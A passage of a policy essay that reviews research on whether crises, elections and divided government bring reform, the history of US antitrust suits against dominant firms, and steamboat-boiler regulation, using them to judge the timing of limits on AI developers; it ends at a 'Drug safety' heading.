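In 1996 the economist Dani Rodrik called the hypothesis that crises bring reform close to a tautology. People consider reform only when they think a policy is failing, and a crisis is an extreme failure, so it is unsurprising that reforms follow crises. To learn something useful, researchers must therefore test a narrower claim, such as that severe crises bring more reform than mild ones.

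Easterly and Drazen (2001) found in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* that countries with extremely high inflation later performed better than those with only moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black-market premium, the gap between the official price of foreign currency and its price on the street. They found no such pattern for large budget deficits, large current account deficits (when a country pays more abroad than it earns there) or shrinking economies. They suggest that foreign aid may help explain the results, and aid can make it less painful to put off a reform.

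Their finding on budget deficits conflicts with that of Alesina and colleagues, who found that governments cut deficits especially sharply once deficits passed 10.6% of GDP. The two studies' findings on inflation agree. If the pattern is real, a country can tolerate moderately bad conditions for a long time and still act quickly when they become extreme. Applying this to AI would require knowing what counts as extreme, and nobody has a scale of AI incidents comparable to an inflation rate.

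#### Political crises and economic crises

*Crises, What Crises?* (Campos, Hsiao and Nugent, 2010) compared economic and political crises as explanations for why governments freed trade and loosened labour-market rules, using data from about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. Its trade measure drew on an older classification that treats a country as closed if it meets any one of five conditions, such as average tariffs of 40% or more. Its political measures covered how unstable, divided and durable each political system was.

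They concluded that political crises did more than economic ones to bring about both kinds of reform. When they repeated an earlier analysis of Latin America, economic crises at first showed some effect, but it disappeared once they added political crises to the equation. Perhaps economic trouble leads to reform only when it also upsets the government. Campos and Nugent (2011), in *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?*, applied the result to the global financial crisis and argued that governments had so far failed to use it to make reforms.

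This is the finding in the crisis literature that most favours the hypothesis that political power decides. But a political crisis is much more disruptive than the replacement of a committee chairman or a change of mind in the White House. The study also mostly uses five-year averages, because much of the labour-market data comes in that form. These can't show whether the government fell before the reform or because of it. Identifying a political window requires knowing the order of events within a few months.

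#### A test with a comparison group

*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) uses a stronger design. It covers 70 countries from 1973 to 2006 and 306 financial crises: 107 banking crises, 106 bouts of inflation above 20%, and 93 defaults on domestic or foreign debt. It measures reform with seven indices, each running from 0 to 1, for agriculture, tariffs, payments for trade, telephone and electricity networks, banking, securities markets, and the movement of capital across borders. A higher score generally means freer markets, so a fall after a crisis means the state has taken more control.

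They use difference-in-differences, which compares how much an index changed in a country during the five years from the start of a crisis with how much it changed over the same years in countries not entering a crisis. The comparison is valid if the index would have moved in parallel in both groups without the crisis. To check this, they looked at the five years before each crisis and found few signs that the index was already moving differently in the countries heading for one.

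| Index | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | +0.012 | +0.005 | −0.014 |
| Tariffs | +0.004 | +0.014 | +0.012 |
| Payments for trade | **−0.040** | −0.022 | **−0.072** |
| Telephone and electricity networks | −0.013 | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Banking | **−0.036** | −0.019 | **−0.077** |
| Securities markets | −0.021 | −0.004 | **−0.064** |
| Movement of capital | **−0.050** | −0.028 | **−0.080** |

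Bold figures differ from zero at the 5% level of statistical significance. None of the seven estimates for democracies does, but they are still informative. Adding two standard errors to each gives at most about 0.04, so the data are hard to reconcile with the idea that financial crises usually lead democracies to liberalise a great deal. The data are more compatible with a modest move away from liberalisation. For banking, the range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from a fall of about 0.045 to a rise of less than 0.01.

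In autocracies, the indices for trade payments, banking and capital movement fell by between 11% and 17% of their average levels. Gokmen and colleagues think rulers who feared losing power were protecting powerful business interests. Anti-government demonstrations became more common in autocracies after a crisis, and the yearly chance of a change to democracy roughly doubled, from about 2% to 4%. In surveys, opinion also shifted towards state ownership. Gokmen and colleagues admit that rulers might have encouraged that shift by blaming markets and foreign investors.

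The size of the autocratic effect is less certain than its direction. Accounting for how liberal each country had been before its crisis shrank the estimated fall in the capital index from 0.080 to 0.021.

The paper suggests that opposing pressures cancelled out in democracies. Crises made democracies about 12 percentage points more likely to be under an IMF programme, which usually pushes a government to liberalise. Events that threatened to bring down the government also seemed to become more frequent, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. The paper cites Mian and colleagues (2014), who found that after financial crises, governing coalitions shrink and legislatures become more fragmented. If that is right, a crisis can close a political window by adding people who can block a measure.

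Other studies also cast doubt on the hypothesis. Fidrmuc and Mayes's *Crises, Reforms and Ideology* took governments' political leanings into account and found little evidence that crises lead to reform. *Financial Crises and Liberalisation*, by Saka, Campos and colleagues, looked at 94 countries from 1973 to 2015 for the opposite response, in which governments regulate finance again because of a crisis, and found reversals of liberalisation. This matters for AI because new rules on AI companies are much more like new rules on banks than like the lifting of a tariff. A study that counts only liberalisation as reform can find none after a crisis even when governments are passing new laws.

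### Why the results differ

The studies use the words "crisis" and "reform" for different things.

| Study | What counts as a crisis | What counts as reform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alesina and colleagues | Deficit or inflation in the top quarter | A fall in the deficit or inflation | Larger falls, above all under strong governments |
| Easterly and Drazen | Extreme values, compared with moderate ones | Better performance afterwards | Support only for inflation and the black-market premium |
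| Campos and colleagues | Political and economic crises | Freer trade and labour markets | Political crises matter more |
| Gokmen and colleagues | Banking, debt and inflation crises | Freer markets on seven indices | No clear effect in democracies, more state control in autocracies |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes. A government has to lower inflation to end an inflation crisis, but it doesn't have to deregulate its telephone companies. Alesina and colleagues similarly argue that runaway inflation can't last very long, while a country can keep costly trade restrictions for decades without a deep crisis. The absence of a federal AI law looks more like the trade restrictions, at least until some harm becomes too frequent for people to tolerate.

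A study that tracks a country from its worst year onward will find some improvement almost automatically. Comparing the country with others can remove part of that effect. Combining different types of government can also mislead. In the 2021 study, the results for all 70 countries suggest that crises reverse liberalisation in general, but the separate results by type of government show this clearly only for autocracies.

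In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Mahmalat and Curran (2018) reviewed the evidence and criticized how researchers identify crises. In most studies, a crisis is any case where an economic figure passes a fixed threshold. But politicians respond to what people regard as a crisis and to how serious they think a reform's drawbacks would be, and both vary by country. For example, 15% inflation would alarm people used to 2% but might please people who had just lived through 60%.

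This criticism seems right but is hard to act on. Researchers who identify crises by the strength of the public reaction may count only those that led to reform. As with political windows, they can avoid this by judging whether an event was a crisis before they know the outcome, for example from opinion polls taken in the weeks after it. By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in would count as a crisis for AI policy only if polls or legislators' statements showed alarm at the time, whether or not a law followed.

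### New governments and approaching elections

New governments are often said to have a honeymoon, a period after an election when they can pass measures that would be too difficult later. In the war-of-attrition model, this is because an election shows which side is stronger, so the losers may give in, whereas shortly before an election both sides have reason to wait for the result. A simpler explanation is that voters may forget an unpopular measure before the next election. Both explanations predict early reform, so they are hard to tell apart by looking at when reforms happen.

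Alesina and colleagues found a small honeymoon effect for deficits. Each additional year left in the executive's term was associated with an extra cut of about 0.2 points of GDP, so a government with four years left would cut the deficit by about 0.6 points more than one with a single year left. Being in crisis added about 2 points to the cut. New governments did not respond to crises significantly more strongly than old ones, and there was no honeymoon effect for inflation. The paper also reports that earlier work by Hamann and Prati (2002) did find governments more likely to bring down very high inflation immediately after a change of leader.

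*Structural Reforms and Elections* (Alesina, Furceri and colleagues, 2020) examined how voters respond to reform, using data on liberalising reforms and election results from 66 democracies. It found that governments lost votes when they reformed shortly before an election. The economic benefits took years to appear, and voters did not seem to allow for the delay. Governments also lost votes when they reformed during a downturn, but often gained votes when they reformed during an expansion. Elected politicians therefore have a reason to avoid reform when the crisis hypothesis expects it, which may partly explain why crises have so little effect in democracies.

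Governments appear to know about the electoral risk. Strobl, Bäck and colleagues (2021), in *Electoral Cycles in Government Policy Making*, found that governments in 13 western European countries were less inclined to introduce austerity measures (benefit cuts and tax rises) as an election came closer.

Limits on AI developers may not follow the same calendar as austerity. Austerity hurts many voters at once and brings benefits later, so a government wants to pass it early in its term. A licensing rule for five companies would impose direct costs on very few voters. If the rule is popular, its sponsors might prefer to pass it just before an election. They would prefer to pass it early if voters came to associate it with lost jobs or more expensive software.

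Most of the evidence from honeymoon studies concerns new executives. A midterm election, such as the one in November 2026, can change the legislature but leaves the same president holding the veto, so these studies offer little reason to expect unusual activity in early 2027.

### Divided government in the United States

Government is divided when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew challenged political scientists' long-held assumption that divided government prevented important laws from passing. He did so by counting the major laws that Congress passed from 1946 to 1990.

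He counted the laws that journalists had described as important in their reviews of each session, then added laws that policy specialists later considered important in their fields, for a total of 267 major laws. Congress passed an average of 12.8 of them in each two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government, a difference of less than 10%.

The strongest objection is that Mayhew counted the laws that passed but not the ones that failed. If Congress passes 12 major laws in each of two terms, but there is serious demand for 20 in the first and 30 in the second, the counts are the same even though 40% of the demand goes unmet in the first term and 60% in the second. Sarah Binder, in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999), estimated demand by using editorials in *The New York Times* to list the issues on the national agenda, and found that a larger share of them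 ended in deadlock under divided government. Disagreement between the House and the Senate, which doesn't involve the president, also increased deadlock.

Her method has its own weakness, because it depends on one newspaper's view of what Congress should discuss. But without some list of failures, a Congress that did little because it faced few demands looks the same as one that blocked many.

In *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress*, Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000) sorted laws by importance. Using judgements made at the time, they found that Congress passed about 30% fewer landmark laws under divided government. It passed about as many laws of the next rank, and more trivial ones. Mayhew's total could therefore stay nearly level while landmark laws became rarer.

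This fits the earlier point that the deciding vote affects a measure's strength as well as its chances of passing. Divided government may leave room for a law on safety plans and incident reports while making a licensing system much less likely. The 30% figure is an average over all subjects in the second half of the twentieth century, when the parties were often closer together than they are now, so it is not a forecast for AI.

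Mayhew's small difference is also compatible with the larger effects in the international data. In many countries, a party that controls the executive and the legislature can pass the laws it wants. Unified control removes fewer obstacles in the United States because the minority party in the Senate can usually still filibuster.

### From budgets to AI companies

These studies provide little direct evidence about limits on powerful firms. Even the banking index in the 2021 study counts both adding and removing limits as reform. It rises when a government abolishes controls on interest rates, makes bank supervisors more independent, or adopts international rules on banks' capital.

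The network index is the measure most relevant to limits on large AI developers. It records whether telephone companies had to connect their rivals' calls, whether electricity companies had been broken into separate businesses, and whether an independent authority issued licences. Many of these measures restrict a dominant firm to promote competition. Gokmen and colleagues found no significant change in this index after financial crises in either type of country. But the public learns nothing about telephone monopolies from a banking panic, so the result can't show how legislators respond when the firms they might regulate have caused the harm.

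None of the studies measured technical readiness. Like most of the theories, they deal with policies that governments already knew how to carry out. Readiness therefore varied too little across the cases for a statistical study to estimate its effect, and its absence from the results isn't evidence that it is unimportant.

The studies count against the claim that technical readiness alone decides the timing of reform. Governments had the tools throughout, yet some acted quickly while others waited for years, and differences in their constitutions and majorities help explain why. But this evidence can't show whether political power is enough on its own or technical readiness is also needed, and it has no bearing on whether a legal deadline would lead engineers to build a missing test.

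The evidence applies most safely to the simplest AI measures. Officials know how to administer a duty to publish a safety plan, just as they know how to administer a tariff cut, so delay in adopting such a duty probably has political causes. For the same reason, an AI accident is a poor basis for predicting that Congress will adopt one, unless the accident changes the position of someone who can block the bill. The evidence is weaker for limits that are harder to administer. If a rule requires a verifier to judge whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable, the delay could come from a political obstacle or from the lack of a method for making that judgment, and the history of deficits and tariffs can't show which.

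## Historical cases of limits on dominant firms

The United States has used antitrust law to limit dominant firms for more than a century. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors. If the government proves a violation, a judge can impose a structural remedy, which splits the company or makes it sell a business, or a conduct remedy, which leaves the company whole but forbids or requires particular behaviour. Congress doesn't vote on these cases, so the veto points are the Justice Department, which can decline to sue or drop a suit, and the courts.

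The table gives the dates of five suits against leading companies of their time. R and D stand for Republican and Democratic presidents, and the last two columns show years since the suit was filed. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) is the source for the Google rulings.

| Company | Suit filed | Judgment, settlement or withdrawal | Remedy took effect | Years to judgment, settlement or withdrawal | Years to remedy |
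|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906, Theodore Roosevelt (R) | Break-up ordered November 1909, upheld May 1911, Taft (R) | December 1911, Taft (R) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| IBM | January 1969, Johnson (D) | Suit dropped January 1982, Reagan (R) | None | 13.0 | None |
| AT&T | November 1974, Ford (R) | Settled January 1982, Reagan (R) | January 1984, Reagan (R) | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Microsoft | May 1998, Clinton (D) | Violation found April 2000, Clinton (D) | November 2002, George W. Bush (R) | 1.9 | 4.5 |
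| Google (search) | October 2020, Trump (R) | Violation found August 2024, Biden (D) | February 2026, Trump (R), in part | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Three of the five suits began under Republican presidents, and all four remedies took effect under Republican presidents, so party alone is a poor predictor of who restrains large firms. If the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry into AI developers led to a suit in early 2027, and the case moved at the pace of these four, a remedy would take effect between mid-2031 and early 2036.

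Five famous cases are a selected sample. They leave out every suit that officials considered but never filed, and those suits would provide most of the evidence of a closed political window.

### Standard Oil

Standard Oil refined close to 90% of American oil when Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, but the federal government didn't sue the company until 1906. The delay was partly political. Before the suit, Theodore Roosevelt had made the power of large companies a national issue, and the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil had angered the public by 1904.

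But for much of that time it was also unclear whether the legal tool would work. In 1895 the Supreme Court held that the act did not reach a monopoly in sugar refining. In 1904 the Court broke up Northern Securities, a railway holding company with a structure much like Standard Oil's. Roosevelt's own administration had brought that suit, so a political decision had helped to create the tool.

Standard Oil's market was also changing. In 1906 its main product was still kerosene for lamps, but electric light was spreading and cars needed petrol. New oil fields in Texas and elsewhere supplied new rivals, and by 1911 the company's share of refining had fallen to about two-thirds. The break-up still made sense because the same pipelines and refineries served the petrol trade.

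Standard Oil's holding company was fairly easy to divide because it owned shares in more than 30 separately incorporated businesses. Its shareholders received a stake in each of the 34 resulting companies, so the same people owned supposed competitors, and most of the companies at first kept to their old territories. Competition grew slowly, although one successor, Standard Oil of Indiana, soon funded a method of getting more petrol from crude oil, which the old headquarters had refused to do.

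### IBM and AT&T: opposite results on one day

On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Ronald Reagan, dropped the suit against IBM and announced that AT&T had agreed to a break-up. Because the same official made both decisions, party and ideology cannot easily explain why the cases ended differently.

The Johnson administration sued IBM in 1969, on its last working day in office, when mainframes dominated the computer industry and IBM made most of them. Later that year IBM began selling software separately from its machines, which historians attribute partly to the threat of antitrust action. The trial didn't start until 1975 and was still going more than six years later, when Baxter called the case "without merit". By then many customers were buying minicomputers from other companies, and IBM's new personal computer had several rivals.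 A break-up designed for the mainframe business of 1969 would have done little for buyers of these newer machines.

When the government sued AT&T in 1974, the company ran most local telephone networks and nearly all long-distance service, and made its own equipment. Long-distance calls had once needed expensive cables, but microwave radio could carry them between towers, which let a small company, MCI, compete on busy routes. The Federal Communications Commission approved MCI's first line in 1969, and a 1977 court ruling opened the way for it to sell ordinary long-distance calls.

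MCI's customers still needed AT&T's local wires at both ends of a call, which gave AT&T the means and a motive to obstruct its rival. With the new technology, long distance could support competition while local service remained a monopoly, so the logical place to divide the company was between the two. This division was also practical because AT&T's local businesses were already separate companies.

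In September 1981 Judge Harold Greene made defeat look likely for AT&T when he refused to dismiss the case and said the evidence showed that the company had broken the law in several ways over many years. The defence and commerce secretaries wanted to drop the suit, but the attorney general and his deputy had stepped aside because of past ties to AT&T, which left the decision to Baxter. Reagan did not overrule him. An administration with no reputation for attacking large firms thus broke up the largest company in the country, partly because the power to drop the case happened to rest with Baxter.

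In 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 local companies. These became seven regional groups, which had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms. In return, AT&T could enter the computer business, which a 1956 settlement had prohibited. Fibre-optic cable was starting to replace microwave links by then, but the new carriers still needed local connections. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to just over half in 1994.

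The comparison supports the view that a limit needs both political backing and a workable target, because the two industries were in different states under the same administration. But Baxter's own theory of when monopolies were dangerous may also explain the different outcomes, since it applied much better to a company that controlled local wires than to a computer maker.

### Microsoft: the court and the election

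When the government sued Microsoft in 1998, almost all personal computers ran its Windows operating system. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because programmers could write software for the browser instead of for Windows. In June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-system company and an applications company. By then, Microsoft's browser had overtaken Netscape's.

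In September 2001, eight months after George W. Bush took office, his Justice Department said it would no longer seek to break up Microsoft. The election alone does not explain this decision. Government lawyers were still defending the break-up before an appeals court in February, under the new president. On 28 June the court's seven judges, who included appointees of both parties, unanimously upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the remedy. CNN Money (2001) reported that the court also barred the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, from the case because his public comments had violated judicial ethics.

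The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Informs Microsoft of Plans for Further Proceedings* (2001) attributed the September decision to the appeals ruling and the need for prompt and certain relief. The department also dropped its claim that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows, which the appeals court had sent back for reconsideration under a stricter standard.

The election probably still mattered. John Ashcroft, Bush's attorney general, had avoided committing to the lawsuit at his confirmation hearings, according to HeraldNet's *Justice Department drops Microsoft case*. The appeals court had not forbidden a break-up, so a different administration could have asked the new judge for one.

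An attempt to break up Microsoft would probably have failed, because the appeals court wanted a clearer causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before any judge imposed a structural remedy. Several states refused to join the federal settlement and asked for more, including that Microsoft publish its browser's code. In a later ruling on Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta recounts that the courts treated this request as structural and found that it failed the test. A break-up would have been a more drastic remedy than publishing one program's code, so it was unlikely to meet the same standard. CRN's *U.S. Decides Against Further Microsoft Antitrust Filing* describes Massachusetts and West Virginia continuing to appeal. West Virginia settled in 2003, and Massachusetts lost in 2004.

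The court was therefore the main reason the break-up was abandoned, and the election removed any remaining chance of reviving it. The change of administration may have had more effect on the conduct terms, which the government could negotiate freely. From November 2002 Microsoft had to disclose technical information to makers of rival software and could not punish computer makers for installing rival products. Netscape had almost disappeared by then, so these rules could only help later competitors.

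### Google and generative AI

Before ChatGPT existed, the first Trump administration sued Google for paying phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI, which produces text or images on request, as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 did. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in his September 2025 opinion that the arrival of generative AI products had changed the course of the case.

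It affected some parts of the remedy far more than others.

| Subject | What the government wanted | What Mehta ordered | Effect of generative AI on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Google's browser | A sale | No sale | Little or none |
| Payments for default placement | A ban | Payments allowed, but no exclusive contracts | A supporting reason to allow them |
| Search data and results | Broad sharing with rivals | Narrower sharing | AI companies became eligible |
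| Length of the order | Up to ten years | Six years | A main reason for the shorter term |

Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome mainly because, under the Microsoft precedent, he could not find a strong enough causal link between Google's illegal contracts and its monopoly. The contracts had helped Google keep the monopoly, but so had its better product. He also doubted that a sale was practical, because Chrome relies on Google's computing systems for sign-in, security and updates, and over 80% of its users live outside the United States.

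Google's payments to its partners exceeded $26 billion in 2021. Mehta accepted that a ban on these payments could open the market, but he feared the side effects. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it might go out of business. Partners might also keep Google as the default without payment, which would save Google billions of dollars. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies that might compete with Google in search, which strengthened the case for caution. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not return.

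Google argued that AI had already made search competitive and that no remedy was needed beyond a ban on exclusive contracts. Mehta disagreed. Microsoft had added AI to Bing without gaining market share, as far as he knew, and Neeva, an AI search company, had left the market. Chatbots also needed good search results to check and update their answers (grounding). He therefore extended the remedy to AI, barring Google from making exclusive deals for its Gemini assistant and allowing companies such as OpenAI to apply for its search data.

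#### From order to working remedy

The two sides then disagreed about what counted as a "GenAI product". The government's definition would have covered AI features in Google's photo and email services, while Google's would have excluded some of its own future products. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, Mehta adopted the government's wording but restricted it to products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. He settled the definition three months after deciding on the remedy, which suggests that uncertainty about what a limit covers need not delay it for long when someone has the authority to decide.

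The practical tools have taken longer. Mehta set up a technical committee to work out how Google could share data without exposing its users, and allowed one year of the six-year term for this. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google did not yet have to provide any data, because the committee had not set licence terms, privacy safeguards or criteria for eligible companies. By late October Mehta was worried about the continuing delay, according to Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026). Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026) reported that in November the committee told Mehta that Google could feasibly share search results with AI companies while preventing their use for grounding.

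This sequence fits the hypothesis that a decision creates readiness, since the court ordered the sharing before anyone had worked out how to do it. Deciding first also has a drawback, because unless Mehta extends the order, further delay leaves rivals less time to use the data.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, or at least to keep AI companies from receiving the data, arguing that their products did not exist in the period covered by the suit. The Justice Department and most of the states filed their own appeal in February 2026, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) describes a July brief that challenges the decision to allow payments. Dreid (2026) reports in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be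 Default* that state enforcers asked in October for a ban on paying for default placement. The court will hear the case in January, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

The government's position has therefore survived two changes of party in the White House. The first Trump administration filed the suit, the Biden administration took it to trial, and the second Trump administration is asking for a tougher remedy than the judge granted. The resistance has come from the courts. In a separate case about Google's advertising technology, a Virginia judge also refused a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

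### When new technology makes a remedy pointless

These cases suggest that a remedy's usefulness depends on whether the new technology still needs something the dominant firm controls. Buyers of minicomputers and personal computers did not need IBM's mainframes, so a remedy aimed at mainframes had lost most of its purpose by 1982. MCI's microwave network still needed AT&T's local wires, and the remedy became a duty to connect rivals. In the Microsoft case, the judge extended the disclosure rules to server software because servers had become the newest threat to Windows and needed technical information from Microsoft to work with it.

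By this test, generative AI has so far changed the form of the Google remedy but has not made it pointless. Chatbots still rely on search, and Google can promote its own AI products through its search engine and browser. An Apple executive testified that searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots, but no rival search engine had taken market share from Google. The case for sharing Google's data would weaken if AI companies built their own equally good sources of information.

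Critics think Mehta expected too much from AI. Sharma (2026) argues in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that Google can keep outbidding rivals for default placement. He notes that Apple agreed to put Gemini into its Siri assistant soon after the judgment. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that none of Google's AI competitors has a comparable customer base. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will restore competition without help, though nobody can judge the data-sharing remedy until sharing begins.

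The test gives a different result for safety. If twenty companies learn to build a product that only one could build before, the monopoly is gone and an antitrust remedy is no longer needed. But if the product is dangerous, regulators now have twenty companies to supervise. A break-up could also improve competition while making a safety rule harder to enforce. Antitrust normally requires proof that a company has already broken the law, whereas an AI licence would apply before any harm occurred. The cases are therefore better evidence of how long it takes to restrain a powerful firm than of which restraints would make AI safer.

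### Does enforcement follow the party in power?

Counts of antitrust cases cover far more of the government's activity than five famous suits. *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022) combines earlier counts with evidence on what voters and politicians wanted. The figures below are its yearly averages for the Justice Department, taken from work by Joseph Gallo and colleagues. The last row converts totals of at least 221 and 22 cases into averages.

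| Type of case | 1955–1979 | 1980–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 52 | 77 |
| Criminal cases | 21 | 61 |
| Civil cases | 31 | 16 |
| Cases against Fortune 500 companies | 21 | 6 |
| Monopolisation, exclusion and restrictions on suppliers or dealers | At least 8.8 | 1.2 |

The department brought more cases in the later period, but it shifted its focus from large corporations to price-fixing by smaller firms. Vivek Ghosal, whom Lancieri and colleagues also cite, used a statistical test to find the years when average enforcement changed. Total civil cases and monopolisation cases dropped in 1972, merger cases in 1974, and cases against agreements that restrain trade in 1981.

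Republicans held the White House in all three years. But the president's party does not by itself explain the decline, because enforcement did not recover under Democrats. By another count, the department's lawsuits fell steadily from about 100 a year in the early 1980s to just over 25 in 2018, a period that includes eight years each of Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. Averages over long periods could still hide smaller differences between the parties.

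Voters don't seem to have asked for the decline in antitrust enforcement. In 1959, 38% of Americans agreed that many of the largest companies should be broken up, and by 1981 the figure was 53%. Presidents and winning party platforms did not call for weaker enforcement either, and after 1980 they mostly stopped mentioning antitrust. Lancieri and colleagues conclude that regulators and judges made nearly all the important decisions, with little democratic accountability.

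Lancieri and colleagues also reject the usual explanation that economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago showed much of the old enforcement was harmful. By the 1980s and 1990s, other economists had largely replaced the Chicago view in universities, but the law hardly changed in response. They think the earlier ideas succeeded because they suited big business, which promoted them. This counts against the claim that expert knowledge decides timing by itself, because officials adopted one set of ideas and largely ignored the next.

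The evidence for business influence is less direct than the case counts. It relies heavily on who gained from weaker enforcement. Lawsuits can also become rarer because companies learn what the law allows. The legal scholar Eleanor Fox praises the article for showing how deeply corporations influenced policy, but disputes its suggestion that judges and regulators misled the public when they promised to uphold antitrust law.

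In antitrust, political power seems to lie less with the winning party than with the officials and judges it appoints, and the judges stay for decades. A new president can replace the head of the antitrust division within months, but the division must still argue its cases before judges appointed by several earlier presidents. An AI bill depends on Congress and the president, so an election could change its prospects much faster than it could change the outcome of a suit against Google.

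## Historical cases in which the technology was or was not ready

Judges in antitrust cases have usually known what conduct they were forbidding and could tell afterwards whether it had stopped, but regulators of steam boilers, new drugs, car exhaust, ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear tests could not always do so. In these five cases the technical means and the political opportunity arrived at different times, which makes it easier to see the effect of each without the other. Because the cases were chosen for that reason, they can show how the two interact, but not how often they arrive at different times.

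### Steamboat boilers

In 1824 a boiler on the steamboat *Aetna* burst in New York harbour and killed 13 people. Members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure boilers, but they knew almost nothing about steam engines and the idea lapsed. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, argues that ignorance delayed regulation more than anything else. Engineers blamed explosive gas, lightning or cold water striking hot iron, and each theory implied a different rule.

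After a boiler explosion killed about 60 people at Memphis in 1830, Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. The planned experiments cost about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the federal government had never before advanced money for private research. A team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache measured steam in a small glass boiler and burst other boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that water did not break down into explosive hydrogen, and that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. They also found that spraying water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, contrary to what many engineers believed. Another team measured how heat weakened iron and copper. The Institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum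 standards and penalties.

Congress therefore had an explanation and an outline for a law, but did not act on them at first. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838 at President Martin Van Buren's urging, but the House would not act on it. In April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing between 120 and 190 people, and the House then passed the bill.

In July, the U.S. Congress followed with a weak law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It required an inspector to certify every six months whether a boat's boilers were, in his opinion, "sound and fit for use", but gave him no standard for deciding. The inspector's only income from the work was a $5 fee paid by the boat's owner.

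A better test, the hydrostatic test, already existed. The inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps the pressure above its working level. A bad boiler leaks or splits but doesn't explode, because water hardly compresses and so stores little energy. A Philadelphia committee had recommended pressure tests in 1817, and France used them. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce called the hydrostatic test the only practicable way to measure a boiler's strength and complained that inspectors seldom or never used it, because the law did not require it. Some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the boat.

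The committee also doubted that the country had enough competent inspectors outside a few places, so technical readiness was incomplete even though the test existed. The new science had not reached everyone either. The committee's report still blamed explosions partly on spray turning instantly to steam in an overheated boiler, which the Institute's experiments had contradicted. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that the Institute's separate printing ran to only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from it in a report printed in 10,000 copies.

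#### The Act of 1852

Congress passed a much stronger law in August 1852. Seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Steamboat owners in the West also wanted a change, partly so that the government would pay for inspections. They got that, and they persuaded Congress to drop a clause of the 1838 law that treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence.

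The new law gave inspectors a number to enforce. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron a quarter of an inch thick, could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch and had to survive a yearly test at 165. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this one. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly

stress = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × thickness)

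For the standard boiler, that gives a stress in the metal of 110 × 42 ÷ 0.5, or 9,240 pounds per square inch, at working pressure and 13,860 during the test. A boiler twice as wide, made of the same plate, would reach the same stress at half the pressure, so an inspector applying the same stress limit would allow it 55 pounds per square inch. Anyone with a pump and a gauge could check compliance.

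Langlois and colleagues estimated each law's effect on explosions per million person-miles (one person travelling one mile) on western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They detected no effect from the 1838 law, but their estimate for the 1852 law implies about 65% fewer explosions than expected without it. For 1853, their model predicts 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles without the law, compared with an actual rate of 0.0022. By 1860 the gap was smaller, with a predicted rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022.

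That estimate probably gives the law too much credit. The explosion rate had already fallen from about 0.02 in the mid-1830s to less than 0.01 by 1850. Pumps that kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was stopped also came into wider use shortly before the law. Only eight years of data follow it, and Langlois and colleagues themselves suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. The comparison between the two laws is still informative, because Congress passed both after disasters but only the second specified what inspectors should measure.

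### Drug safety

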